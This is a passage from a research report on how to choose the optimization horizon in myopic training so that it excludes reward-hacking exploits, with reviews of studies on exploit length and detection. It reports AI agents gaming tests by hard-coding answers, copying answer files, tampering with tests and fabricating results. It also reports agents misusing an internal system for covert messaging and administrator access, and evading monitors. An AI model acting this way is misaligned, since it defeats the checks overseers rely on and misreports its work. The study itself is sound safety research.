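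Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the median onset for eight ways of training a model with 4 billion. The predictions had an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the larger model, trained in the same way.

But the simulator can't estimate the length of an exploit. Deng and colleagues studied two exploits that each fit into a single response, so both have $L=1$ and every horizon includes the payoff. In one, the model writes its own version of the function that is supposed to test its code. In the other, it hard-codes the answers to examples in the prompt. The simulator's prediction is also a number of training updates, which has no fixed relation to the number of steps in an exploit. A single-step exploit may appear late in training because the model rarely tries it.

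The data are more useful as a warning about horizon sweeps. Onset varied between repeated runs and also changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem. For one setting with a lower learning rate, the simulator and the five real runs both had an error of exactly zero. This is probably because hacking never reached 50% in any run, in which case Deng and colleagues record the last update as the onset. In a horizon sweep, those runs would have looked like evidence that the exploit was out of reach.

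A simulator of this kind could still help if researchers fitted it to runs with different horizons and planted exploits of known length. They might then be able to tell whether a run was clean only because it was too short. Collecting this data would take a lot of compute, though. Deng and colleagues needed about 49 GPU-hours for each run of the larger model, on coding tasks with only one step. At that rate, five runs at each of 20 horizons would take about 4,900 GPU-hours, and tasks with many steps would take longer.

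### Searching under a step limit

Researchers can search for exploits without waiting for training to discover them, by asking a capable agent to find one that takes a single step, then one that takes two, and so on. Every exploit that works puts an upper limit on the minimum setup length. The searcher needs the same tools as the agent in training, including any scripts and subagents, or the exploits it finds will be longer than the shortest ones available to that agent. A searcher that knows more than the trained agent may find exploits shorter than any that agent would find, but this errs on the safe side.

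A search that finds no exploits is only strong evidence if the searcher is good at finding them. One way to test the searcher is to count how many known exploits it rediscovers. Zheng and colleagues did this for two tools that look for exploits by reading a task's files, without running an agent or limiting the number of steps. The table shows how many known exploits each tool recovered in full on two benchmarks.

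| Tool | ClawsBench | Terminal-Bench 3 |
|---|---|---|
| BenchJack | 94% | 23% |
| BenchShield | 100% | 77% |

BenchJack does almost as well as BenchShield on ClawsBench, where the tasks are similar, and much worse on the more varied Terminal-Bench 3. A designer therefore can't assume that a searcher that does well in one environment will do well in another. Repeating the search helps. The table combines five attempts, while a single attempt by BenchShield on Terminal-Bench 3 recovered 66% on average.

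Estimating the length distribution requires a separate recovery rate for each exploit length, because a tool could find nearly all two-step exploits and hardly any ten-step ones. Researchers could measure these rates by planting exploits of various lengths, although planted exploits may be easier to find than natural ones.

### Exhaustive search of a formal model

If the designers can describe the environment as a finite set of states and transitions, a computer can check every possible sequence of steps up to a given length. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (1999), introduced this technique, called bounded model checking, to find errors in systems such as computer circuits. For a limit of $b$ transitions, the checker builds a logical formula:

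$$I(s_0) \wedge \bigwedge_{i=0}^{b-1} T(s_i, s_{i+1}) \wedge \bigvee_{i=0}^{b} B(s_i)$$

The first part requires $s_0$ to be a permitted starting state, the middle part requires each later state to be a possible successor of the one before, and the last part requires at least one state to be bad. A solver looks for values that make the whole formula true. Any it finds describe a path to a bad state, called a counterexample. If it finds none, no such path exists within $b$ transitions. The checker starts with $b=0$ and raises the limit by one each time, so the first counterexample it finds is as short as possible.

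To look for exploits, a designer could define a bad state as one in which the agent has just collected undeserved reward, and count each transition as one step. In the Camera Dropbox layout with the boxes side by side, the search would first find the exploit at $b=12$. The search would be easy because there are fewer than 2,000 ways to arrange the agent and the boxes on the grid.

The checker's count needs adjusting because it begins at the starting state, whereas $L$ counts from the first setup action. If an agent has to do fifty steps of honest work before a two-step exploit, the checker returns 52 instead of 2. The designer can avoid this by letting the search start from any state that honest behaviour can reach. The shortest path then begins with the action that departs from honest behaviour.

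An unsuccessful search doesn't rule out a longer counterexample. *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking* (Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, 2004) defines a *completeness threshold* as a number such that, if there is no counterexample up to that length, there is none at all. The smallest threshold is the length of the shortest counterexample if the system has an error, and 0 if it has none. Finding the smallest threshold is therefore at least as hard as determining whether the system has an error.

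In practice, researchers use a larger number that they can derive from the system's structure, such as the *diameter*, which is the greatest number of transitions between any two states by the shortest route. The system can get to any reachable state within that many transitions, so a search to that depth will find a bad state if the system can reach one. The diameter can grow exponentially with the number of variables. For example, a counter with 30 binary digits takes more than a billion steps to run through all its values. Clarke and colleagues say counters are the main cause of such long paths in hardware, but add that about a quarter of the components in one earlier study had a diameter below 20.

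A designer choosing a horizon only needs to search to depth $k$ to show that no exploit takes $k$ steps or fewer. Biere and colleagues obtained a result of this kind for a circuit that shares a resource among several users. They had no upper limit on the length of a counterexample, so they showed only that none existed at lengths 5 and 10. That doesn't prove the circuit correct, but a designer with a horizon of 10 wouldn't need to search any deeper.

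The result applies to the model, and the real environment may differ from it. If the model allows at least everything that can happen in the real environment, its shortest exploit is at most as long as the real one, so any error underestimates the minimum length, which is safe. If the model leaves out a shortcut, its minimum is too high.

Zheng and colleagues found gaps of this sort in their own formal model, which describes how a benchmark run moves from setup through the agent's work to the final reward. The model omits individual commands, so the length of a path through it isn't the length of an exploit. According to the model, scoring the agent's work in a separate environment completely blocks several types of exploit. In practice, this removed the exploits from only 82% to 95% of the tasks where agents had used them, depending on the type. Some of the remaining exploits used the public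 web, which the model treated as harmless information. Others hid code inside the one file the agent was supposed to submit, which the model treated as a single object with no contents.

### Biases in a sample of exploits

A formal search covers every path in its model, but the other methods produce a list of exploits that somebody happened to find. Let $f(\ell)$ be the true share of exploits with length $\ell$, and $d(\ell)$ the chance of detecting one of them. The share in the list will then be about

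$$g(\ell) = \frac{d(\ell)\, f(\ell)}{\sum_{j} d(j)\, f(j)}$$

If half of all exploits take 2 steps and half take 20, and researchers detect 80% of the short ones but 20% of the long ones, their list will contain four short exploits for every long one. But developers tend to fix the obvious exploits first, so a list compiled after those fixes can contain too few short ones.

Instructions also affect which exploits appear on the list. In preliminary experiments for *Aligning Autoresearch*, agents told not to hack rarely did, and they used only a few types of hack. The researchers therefore inserted artificial hacks into 128 of the 169 recordings in HackBench. The lengths of those hacks reflect the researchers' choices and provide little evidence about what agents do.

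Detection is unreliable even when a recording exists. Zheng and colleagues found that a language model that saw only the agent's side of the run was right 36% of the time about whether the agent had cheated. With records from the computer that hosted the benchmark, their system was right in 96% of the cases where it reached a verdict.

All four methods of estimating exploit length require someone to recognize or define the exploit first, so the estimates omit unrecognized exploits. A bounded horizon can discourage exploits that nobody would recognize, but it won't exclude those short enough to fit within it.

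Recorded lengths also tend to exceed the minimum, because agents take needless steps. If an agent tampers with a test and then does thirty steps of unrelated work before collecting its reward, the recorded length includes those thirty steps, even if the agent could have finished right after tampering.

Suppose researchers have found 60 exploits in an environment, and none takes fewer than 3 steps. Assume for the moment that these are a random sample and that all the lengths are correct. If a share $q$ of all exploits were shorter than 3 steps, 60 independent draws would miss all of them with probability $(1-q)^{60}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

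$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

The researchers can therefore be fairly confident that no more than 4.9% of exploits are shorter than 3 steps. But if the environment offers 400 exploits, that still allows about 19 of them. (A calculation that allows for drawing 60 different exploits from the same 400 gives 18.)

So the sample doesn't establish a minimum of 3, because a single shorter exploit would lower it. If exactly one of the 400 takes a single step, a random sample of 60 will miss it 85% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including it, the researchers would need to find 380 of the 400. The bound also doesn't measure harm, since the few exploits they missed could be the most damaging.

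As long as the environment and the agent stay the same, further search can only lower the length of the shortest known exploit. That length is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum, but a designer who wants to keep the horizon below the true minimum needs a lower bound. Setting $k=2$ because the shortest known exploit takes 3 steps could leave undiscovered exploits of one or two steps within the horizon.

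An exploit that is rare early in training can still become common, because RL reinforces whatever earns reward. In one of the environments Deng and colleagues studied, many of the model's early programs were genuine but flawed attempts that passed the visible examples. Programs that clearly hard-coded the answers were much rarer, but they eventually dominated training.

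## What recorded exploits of language-model agents show about length

Researchers published thousands of recordings of cheating language-model agents in 2025 and 2026. Several of the studies discuss length, but usually that of the task or the trajectory rather than the exploit. *Task length* is how much work an honest solution takes, measured in hours, subtasks or lines of code. *Trajectory length* is the number of steps in the whole run. *Exploit length*, $L$, is the number of steps from setup to payoff. If an agent spends 900 steps on a project that would take a programmer a month, and then copies the answers from a file it was not supposed to see, the task and the trajectory are long but $L$ may be 2.

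Other studies measure only how often agents cheat, not how many steps each hack takes. For example, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces a table that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published in June 2025. The table lists hacking rates of 80% with the original prompt, 80% after a request not to cheat, and 95% after a request to use only methods the designer likely intended.

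### Exploits that took thirty steps or more

The best evidence of long exploits comes from *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 large software tasks such as writing a C compiler. The paper reports 1,300 runs, five per task for each of 13 combinations of model and agent software. The agents had between 2 and 10 hours, and the median trajectory was 2,347 steps long.

The researchers used a language model to help rate how suspicious each run was. In 13.8% of runs the agent took at least one step toward an exploit, and in 10.2% the submitted work contained one. GPT-5.5 submitted work containing an exploit in 26% of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5%. These rates are lower bounds because the method misses exploits that leave no trace.

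Desai and colleagues report that several attempts required 30 to 40 steps or more, including one that tampered with the tests during the build. These figures come close to measuring $L$, but the researchers don't say how many attempts took this long or where they started counting steps. In a run of the test-tampering exploit that they describe in detail, the agent worked for about 25 steps, concluded that the task was infeasible, and then turned to cheating. If they counted from the beginning of the run, the exploit itself may have taken as few as 5 to 15 steps. If they counted from the change of plan, it took 30 to 40, plus any of the first 25 steps in which the agent learned something the exploit needed.

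In two other runs, the agents started cheating at about step 513 and at step 1,505. These numbers are positions in the trajectory, not exploit lengths, and the second agent had done a lot of honest work first. To calculate $L$, one would also need to know when the run ended and which earlier steps the exploit depended on.

None of the 132 submitted exploits earned any reward, because the benchmark's checks caught all of them. They have no payoff step, so 30 to 40 is the length they would have had if they had worked. Ordinary RL wouldn't have reinforced them, so a shorter horizon would have made little difference. The recorded attempts may also be unusually long. Before releasing the benchmark, the researchers told agents to look for exploits and fixed the ones the agents found, which probably removed many of the easiest.

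### Longer tasks and more frequent cheating

Agents seem to cheat more on longer tasks. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on four families of tasks, such as processing data and searching through logs. Each family has six subtasks. A model can do each subtask alone or complete a chain in which later subtasks depend on the results of earlier ones. Thaman calls the subtasks steps, but they are much larger than what this report calls a step. In the standard version, successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls.

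Cheating was rare in chains of one or two subtasks and somewhat more common in chains of three or four. It rose sharply at five, to an average of 8.1%, then levelled off or fell slightly in longer chains. The samples are small. Thaman ran five chains of each length per model, or 65 of each length across all models, so if each chain counts once, 8.1% is about five chains.

We would expect more cheating in longer chains even if every exploit took the same number of steps, because they contain more opportunities to cheat. If an agent has an independent 2% chance of cheating on each subtask, it will cheat in about 4% of chains of two and 13% of chains of seven. This can't explain a jump at one particular length, though.

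Thaman attributes the jump to the order of the subtasks. In the first four, the agent can check its own results. The fifth is the first that the grader checks against criteria the agent can't see, such as performance on hidden data. The agent then has to submit something without knowing whether it is right, which makes a shortcut more attractive. This explanation is plausible, especially since the jump appears in all four families. But the rate doesn't rise again at the sixth subtask, as one might expect, since that subtask also has hidden criteria. Moving the hidden check to the third subtask would test the explanation well, because the jump should move with it if the explanation is right.

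Neither explanation implies longer exploits. An agent that makes up its answer to the fifth subtask has cheated on that subtask, however many came before it. However, the most common exploit in chains was to fabricate an intermediate result and skip the work that should have produced it. This exploit starts when the agent writes the false result and is rewarded when the grader accepts later work that depends on that result, which may be several subtasks later. Thaman classifies exploits by type but doesn't report where they start and end.

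*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures task length in lines of code. Its 30 tasks range from a program for reading a data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can see tests of individual features, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. The *reward hacking gap* is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. The 90th percentile of this gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, though the fit is loose ($R^2$ of 0.21).

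Much of this gap comes from integration failures. In a typical case, an agent builds a database whose functions each work alone but fail in combination. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare. It could still count as an exploit, since the definition doesn't require intent and no designer would want such a database. But the agent can pass the visible tests for each function as soon as it has written that function, so a larger program offers more short exploits without requiring any of them to be longer.

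### Exploits are often shorter than honest work

In one of Thaman's examples, the agent has to find certain entries in a large log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 noticed a file that already contained the answers and copied them in two calls. If the reward follows immediately, $L$ is about 2. This is the only successful exploit in these studies for which the researchers report step counts for both the exploit and the honest method.

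The same pattern appears when length is measured in lines of code. On a C compiler task, Zhao and colleagues recorded an agent that wrote a 2,900-line program storing the expected outputs of the visible tests in a table. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Lines of code are a poor guide to the number of steps, since a short script can write a very long table.

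Exploit attempts in SWE-Marathon used between 0.05 and 0.45 times as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. The difference in steps may be smaller, because most of the tokens are old context that the agent's software resends to the model at every call. The models wrote only about 0.5% of the total. If the context grows by the same amount at each step, the total number of tokens is roughly proportional to the square of the number of steps, so a run with 0.05 times the tokens has about 0.22 times the steps, and one with 0.45 times the tokens has about 0.67 times the steps. If the software keeps the context at a constant size, the ratios for steps and tokens are the same. The attempts took fewer steps than honest runs under both assumptions.

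The log task is the reverse of Camera Dropbox, where the exploit took longer than the honest solution and some horizons allowed only the honest solution. In the log task, the exploit takes two calls and the honest solution takes eight, so any horizon $k$ long enough to credit the first honest call with the final reward also allows the exploit. With a shorter horizon, the early honest steps would depend on approval.

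The pattern may partly reflect which exploits agents choose. Thaman argues that agents cheat when an exploit is simpler than the honest solution. To test this, Thaman made the subtasks harder by adding data and checks and tightening limits, while keeping the available exploits the same. The median number of tool calls in successful honest solutions rose from 12 to 23, and every model cheated more. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the latter increase is too small to be significant by itself.

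If Thaman is right, few recorded exploits will take longer than honest work, because agents would usually do the honest work instead. The exceptions would be exploits on tasks the agent considers impossible. The test-tampering run in SWE-Marathon fits this prediction, since the agent gave up on the task before it started to cheat.

### Whether exploits are getting longer

Rogero writes that multiple sources have observed a rise in the number and complexity of steps that exploits require. If so, a short optimization horizon would rule out a growing share of exploits. But Rogero gives no step counts and bases the claim on three reports about particular models and incidents.

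Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a long chain of actions. During a simulated hacking exercise that accidentally had access to the real internet, Claude Mythos 5 had to overcome a series of obstacles before it could publish a malicious software package. It failed repeatedly at one of them, backtracked and found another way. The attack would be hard to compress into a single script because the model had to react to several responses it couldn't have predicted. However, the recorded chain is longer than the shortest version of the attack because it includes the failed attempts.

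Anthropic doesn't report the number of steps or any trend over time, and warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. It's also debatable whether this was reward hacking, because the evaluators had asked the model to break into a system and told it in the prompt that it had no internet access.

The other two reports concern Claude Opus 4.6. In Rogero's summary, METR found that the model tried to hack the tasks in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one benchmark, using various elaborate methods. Anthropic found that the model sometimes worked out which test it was taking and then looked for the answers online, succeeding in 2 of 18 attempts. Elaborate methods probably take more steps than simple ones, but these figures cover only attempts and successes, and don't show how many steps earlier models needed on the same tasks.

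Simpler exploits still occur. Rogero cites a June 2026 study by the coding company Cursor, which used a model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a software benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieving a known answer. Retrieval can be as short as copying the answers in the log task, but the percentage doesn't show how many steps it took in these runs.

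Better defences could also make recorded exploits longer without any change in the models, because an agent that still cheats has to find a longer way to do it. Rogero reports several such cases, including one in which the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub and agents tried other commands. But agents don't always persist. When Thaman removed access to the file with the answers, o3 did the log task honestly. Across all models and tasks, a set of similar restrictions reduced cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed.

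The longest case in Rogero's report took more than two months. During training, OpenAI models exploited an internal software management system, at first to pass messages to each other and later with administrator access. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. Two months is calendar time and could include a very large number of separate episodes. If the access persisted between episodes, later agents had only the remaining steps of the setup to take. A horizon is measured in steps within one episode, so even with a short horizon an agent may reach the payoff of a setup begun in earlier episodes. To prevent this, designers have to reset everything the agent can change between episodes, including systems outside the task.

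These studies can't show whether exploits are getting longer. That would require giving successive models the same tasks with the same defences and measuring $L$ for the exploits that succeed, which none of them did.

### The share of exploits that a horizon would exclude

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) has by far the most successful exploits of these studies. The researchers took 1,860 tasks from public benchmarks, told agents to pass the tests without solving the tasks as intended, and ran more than 40,000 trials. After a second round on the most promising tasks, they had 331 exploitable environments and 3,632 successful exploit trajectories from three models.

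Bercovich and colleagues sorted the exploits by type, with some in more than one category. In 62% of them, the agent wrote a program that passed the tests without doing anything meaningful. In 29% it fabricated the expected output, and in 12% it replaced or modified system software. The researchers don't report step counts, and an exploit's type is only weak evidence of its length. An agent can write a program of the first type in a single edit, whereas it usually has to find out what the tests rely on before modifying system software. But it may also inspect the tests at length before writing a program of the first type.

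Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) report an average of about 26 messages per trajectory in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. That average covers the whole conversation, including the user's messages, and 249 of the 517 trajectories contain no hack. A language model also generated the trajectories under instructions that limited their length and asked for hacks that emerged gradually, so the average reflects those instructions.

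That leaves very few language-model exploits whose length is known even approximately. The table includes two from experiments covered earlier.

| Exploit | Approximate length | Which of $k=1$, $5$ and $20$ exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding the answers (SimHack) | 1 | none |
| Slanting a loan summary (MONA) | 2 | 1 |
| Copying answers from a file (Thaman) | 2 | 1 |
| Tampering with tests during the build (Desai and colleagues) | 30 to 40 or more, or perhaps 5 to 15 | 1 and probably 5; 20 only if the higher figure is right |

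These examples show that exploits exist on both sides of $k=1$, and probably of $k=5$. They can't show what share of exploits falls on each side, because there are only four examples, their steps differ in size, and researchers built two of the environments specifically to study short exploits.

For agents that make one tool call at a time, $k=1$ would probably exclude most exploits in their recorded form, because an agent usually has to look at something before it can exploit it. These studies don't provide enough information to estimate, even roughly, how many exploits $k=5$ or $k=20$ would exclude.

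Recorded length also depends on when the agent copies the answers, because most of these benchmarks score the work only after the agent has finished. If an agent copies the answers at step 3 of a 50-step run, the recorded length is at least 48. If it copies them at step 49 and then submits, the length is 2. A horizon of 20 would reward the second agent for copying but not the first. Recorded lengths would therefore make a horizon look safer than it is. A horizon of 20 would also withhold the final reward from most honest work, since 20 steps are less than 1% of the median SWE-Marathon run.

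Researchers could get a much better estimate without running any new agents. The Terminal Wrench dataset includes the full trajectories, with an average of about 11 successful exploits per environment. Exploits from the same environment are likely to be similar, so it would be sensible to label one at random from each. With 331 labelled exploits, the 95% margin of error for the share that take at most $k$ steps would be no more than

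$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \cdot 0.5}{331}} \approx 0.054$$

or 5.4 percentage points. This would describe an average environment in the dataset, giving each the same weight.

The annotators would have to mark the first action the exploit needed, including reading any files that made it possible, and the step at which the reward arrived. They would also have to record how many operations each step contained, so that lengths could be compared between agents. Zheng and colleagues' labels for their own collection already cover much of this. Replays would then show how much shorter each exploit could have been. An estimate of the harm each exploit would cause is also missing.

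Even with complete labels, Terminal Wrench would show only how agents cheat when researchers tell them to. Agents in SWE-Marathon attempted exploits in 179 runs without being told to, but those exploits earned no reward, so labeling them would show how agents try to cheat but not what training would reinforce.

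## Competing answers on how to choose k

Without a reliable estimate of how long exploits take to set up, designers have to choose a horizon partly on other grounds. They could set $k=1$ and make each step as large as the overseer can evaluate. They could estimate the minimum setup length conservatively and keep $k$ below it. Or they could keep the full horizon and rely on detecting and repairing exploits, which Farquhar and colleagues advised for the systems of early 2025.

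### One-step horizons with large steps

Designers who choose $k=1$ don't need to know how long exploits are, because every exploit of two or more steps yields its reward beyond the horizon. They also avoid the coupling between steps that makes intermediate horizons hard to analyse. They adjust the size of the step instead. Farquhar and colleagues point out that most environments have a natural step to start from, such as one turn of dialogue or one request to a website. If the overseer can't judge a step that size, the designers can split it.

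Something close to this is already common. Developers train chatbots on human ratings of individual responses, and the chatbots learn to get a better rating for their current response, whatever happens later in the conversation.

Larger steps recover some of the performance lost to a short horizon, but they also allow longer exploits within a single step, so this approach depends on the overseer's limits. If an overseer can only follow scripts of up to 40 lines but approves 400-line scripts, an exploit that fits in 400 lines can get through. Designers can at least test for this by planting exploits in steps of different sizes and measuring how many the overseer catches, which seems easier than measuring the length of exploits nobody has found.

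The other weakness is that all long-term planning has to come from approval. Heath suggests trying MONA on content recommendation systems, where a short horizon suits the problem. Heath says the main difficulty there is constructing an approval signal that captures real value to the user instead of engagement.

### What a short horizon costs

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, construct a worst case for an agent that looks $k$ steps ahead. The agent repeatedly chooses between two paths, and neither pays anything for $k$ steps. On the next step, the good path pays $R_{\max}$ and the decoy pays nothing. Both then lead to the same next choice. Since the paths look equally good within $k$ steps, the agent breaks the tie with a separate score for each action, and that score always favours the decoy. In an episode of $H$ steps, the agent misses a total reward of

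$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $H=101$, the loss is 50 at $k=1$, 20 at $k=4$ and 10 at $k=9$.

These figures come from three environments, each with its rewards just beyond the horizon being tested. In the environment built for $k=4$, agents with $k=1$ and $k=4$ both lose 20, while an agent with $k=5$ loses nothing because every reward falls within its horizon. Lengthening the horizon may therefore not reduce the loss at all until the horizon includes the honest reward, and then eliminate it entirely. Designers who know how late the honest rewards arrive can avoid the downsides of a longer horizon that doesn't help.

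The loss also depends on the score that breaks the ties, which under MONA is approval. If approval always favours the good path, even an agent with $k=1$ loses nothing. If it favours the good path 90% of the time, the average loss at $k=4$ falls from 20 to 2. The construction shows how large the loss from a short horizon is when approval is bad, but it is little evidence about the loss when approval is good.

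It also shows why a clever choice of $k$ cannot remove this cost. Suppose the reward at the end of the "good" path is undeserved. The designers now want the agent to miss it, but nothing inside the window has changed, so only approval can distinguish an honest late reward from an undeserved one.

Wang and colleagues also tested a language model that answered questions by following links through a database of facts. When the model chose each link by its immediate score, it often started with an attractive link that led away from the answer. Looking two steps ahead made this less common. When they forced the model to take a correct first link, the different strategies did equally well, and when they forced a bad one, every strategy failed. This suggests that mistakes in approval do the most harm early in an episode. But the experiments varied how the model chose its actions, not how it was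 trained, so the evidence is indirect.

Planning only a short way ahead probably loses less reward on most tasks than in the worst case. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) identifies features of a task that limit this loss when the agent plans with an accurate model. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an agent's environment.) Some of these features depend only on the rewards, and others only on how actions change the state.

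### A horizon below the estimated minimum

If approval is too noisy to guide the agent at $k=1$, a longer horizon lets real rewards provide some of the guidance. This is the main reason to estimate the minimum setup length and set $k$ just below it instead of setting it to 1.

The estimate needs a safety margin, because the agent may find a shorter version of any exploit the designers know about. If the shortest known exploit takes $\hat{L}$ steps and the designers think an agent could compress it by a factor of up to $c$, they need

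$$k \le \left\lceil \frac{\hat{L}}{c} \right\rceil - 1$$

With $\hat{L}=12$, this allows a horizon of 5 for $c=2$ and 3 for $c=3$. For $c=12$ it allows none, because the whole exploit could fit into one step.

The formula is only as reliable as $c$, which is a guess that has to cover both exploits the search missed and improvements to the ones it found. The policy makes most sense where designers can search a complete model of the environment, as they could in Camera Dropbox. For an agent that can write scripts and browse the web, a claim that no exploit takes fewer than six steps would be very hard to defend.

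The rule also gives no value of $k$ when the minimum is 1, as it is in Test-driven Development. Designers who followed it strictly would have to change the environment or give up on training the agent. In practice they would probably accept some exploits and choose $k$ by weighing the harm against the benefit.

### The full horizon with detection and repair

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought it was probably unnecessary because those systems could do only limited harm, and they advised developers to improve monitoring first. Keeping the full horizon also lets an agent learn good strategies that no overseer would have approved in advance.

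"Patching", or changing the reward after someone notices an exploit, assumes that somebody can tell when a run has gone wrong, that the designers can fix the problem without breaking the agent, that they can switch the agent off and replace it, and that they can do all this before any serious damage occurs.

The advice had exceptions even in early 2025. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA might be necessary where designers can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They also warned against full-horizon RL for any system whose reward includes something like a monitor's penalty, unless the designers will accept encoded reasoning like the loan agent's.

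Part of that problem comes from using the monitor as a penalty. Designers can instead use it as an alarm, stopping the run and fixing the environment when it detects an exploit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related proposal, the "monitorability tax", in which developers limit the optimization pressure on a model's written reasoning to keep it transparent. Using the monitor as an alarm reduces the incentive to hide but doesn't remove it. If developers keep fixing whatever sets off the alarm, the exploits that remain will be the ones it misses.

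### Whether newer evidence changes the advice

Evidence since then on fixing exploits directly is fairly encouraging. Simple restrictions prevented most of the cheating in Thaman's benchmark, and the checks in SWE-Marathon caught every exploit that the researchers found in submitted work. Many known exploits are also short and crude. If an agent can find and copy a file of answers in a single step, shortening the horizon won't stop it, but deleting the file will work at any horizon.

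The evidence about detection is mixed. Zheng and colleagues detected cheating far more reliably with the host computer's records than a language model did when it saw only the agent's side of the run. Developers who monitor only what the agent writes therefore have much less protection.

The weakest assumption seems to be that developers can fix a problem before it does damage. In both the two-month exploit at OpenAI and Anthropic's cybersecurity exercise, agents affected real systems before anyone intervened. Neither case shows that a shorter horizon would have helped, because the access at OpenAI may have persisted between episodes and Anthropic was evaluating its model rather than training it.

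None of these cases involved an agent that prevented its developers from replacing it. Farquhar and colleagues expected patching to fail when agents are too widely distributed to patch or when they actively resist it, particularly once models can copy themselves. The recorded cases don't show that either has happened.

The advice therefore still seems right for training in a sealed environment, where developers keep records of the host computer, reset everything between episodes and can check the results, but no longer as a default for agents that can reach shared systems or the open internet. For those agents, developers should seal the environment first, since this also blocks single-step exploits. Where they can't, the case for a short horizon is much stronger than it was in early 2025.

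The case for a short horizon is still weak in one important respect: evidence that it works has grown much less than evidence of hacking. Heath proposes repeating the runs with learned approval for about a million training steps, as in the original experiments. The agents might then learn the task, continue to fail, or start hacking again. Until the result is known, developers who switch to $k=1$ risk replacing a known problem with an agent that doesn't work.

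### A numerical trade-off

Suppose designers can estimate the value $V(k)$ of an agent's honest work at each horizon, the chance $p(k)$ that it learns an exploit, and the harm $h$ that the exploit would do. They should then choose the $k$ that maximizes

$$V(k) - p(k)\,h$$

The table gives an invented example in which episodes last eight steps, so $k=8$ is ordinary RL. In the columns marked "compressed", the agent can carry out every exploit in half as many steps, except those that already take one step.

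| $k$ | Task value | Chance of exploit | Net value, harm 100 | Chance, compressed | Net value, harm 100, compressed | Net value, harm 1,000, not compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.02 | 58 | 0.05 | 55 | **40** |
| 2 | 75 | 0.05 | 70 | 0.10 | **65** | 25 |
| 4 | 85 | 0.10 | **75** | 0.30 | 55 | −15 |
| 8 | 90 | 0.30 | 60 | 0.50 | 40 | −210 |

With a harm of 100 and no compression, the best horizon is 4. If compression halves the lengths, each chance moves up one row, because a horizon of 2 now reaches exploits that used to take 4 steps. At $k=8$ the chance rises to 0.50, because exploits that were too long for the episode now fit. The best horizon falls to 2, which yields 65. Designers who overlook compression and stay at $k=4$ expect 75 but get 55.

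With a harm of 1,000 and no compression, the best horizon is 1. The ranges in between show how much depends on the harm:

| Harm, without compression | Best $k$ |
|---|---|
| Below 25 | 8 |
| 25 to 200 | 4 |
| 200 to 500 | 2 |
| 500 to 3,000 | 1 |
| Above 3,000 | None, since every net value is negative |

If the designers catch and repair a share $d$ of learned exploits before they do harm, the expected harm from each falls to $(1-d)h$. With $h=1{,}000$ and $d=0.9$, the expected harm is 100, and the best horizon is again 4. The full horizon is best only if $d$ is above 0.975. These figures assume that repairs cost nothing and that detection works equally well at every horizon. If longer exploits are harder to detect, as Farquhar and colleagues expect, the required share is higher.

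Task value is the easiest input to measure, as long as designers use an evaluation they trust instead of the training reward, which an exploit would inflate. The chance of learning an exploit is much harder to estimate. If 50 training runs at $k=1$ produce no exploits, the 95% upper bound on the chance is about 5.8%, so designers can't tell from these runs whether it is 2% or 5%. At a harm of 1,000, that difference changes the expected harm by 30 points, twice the gain in task value from raising $k$ from 1 to 2.

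The harm, $h$, is probably the least certain input. A tenfold error in estimating it can move the best horizon from 4 to 1. Designers who think harms of 100 and 1,000 are equally likely should use the average, 550, which narrowly favours $k=1$ over $k=2$, with net values of 49 and 47.5. A single figure for $h$ is also a simplification, since the exploits that a longer horizon adds may do more harm than the short ones.

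So the calculation is more useful for finding out which disagreements affect the choice of $k$, since designers can't use it to determine which horizon is safe. In the example without compression, two designers who disagree about whether the harm is 50 or 150 would both choose $k=4$, but two who disagree about compression would choose different values.

### A case where a safe horizon can be computed

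Mathematics does give a safe horizon for a related problem. Suppose designers train an agent in a simulator that computes rewards correctly but sometimes mispredicts the result of an action. The agent may learn a policy that works only because of the simulator's mistakes, such as a robot gait that depends on unrealistic friction.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this kind of failure in terms of how policies rank. A simulator is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if there are two policies that it ranks in the opposite order from the real environment, with a gap of more than $\varepsilon$ in both. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model error $\delta$ is the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. Theorem 2 shows that no such pair of policies exists if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

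$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

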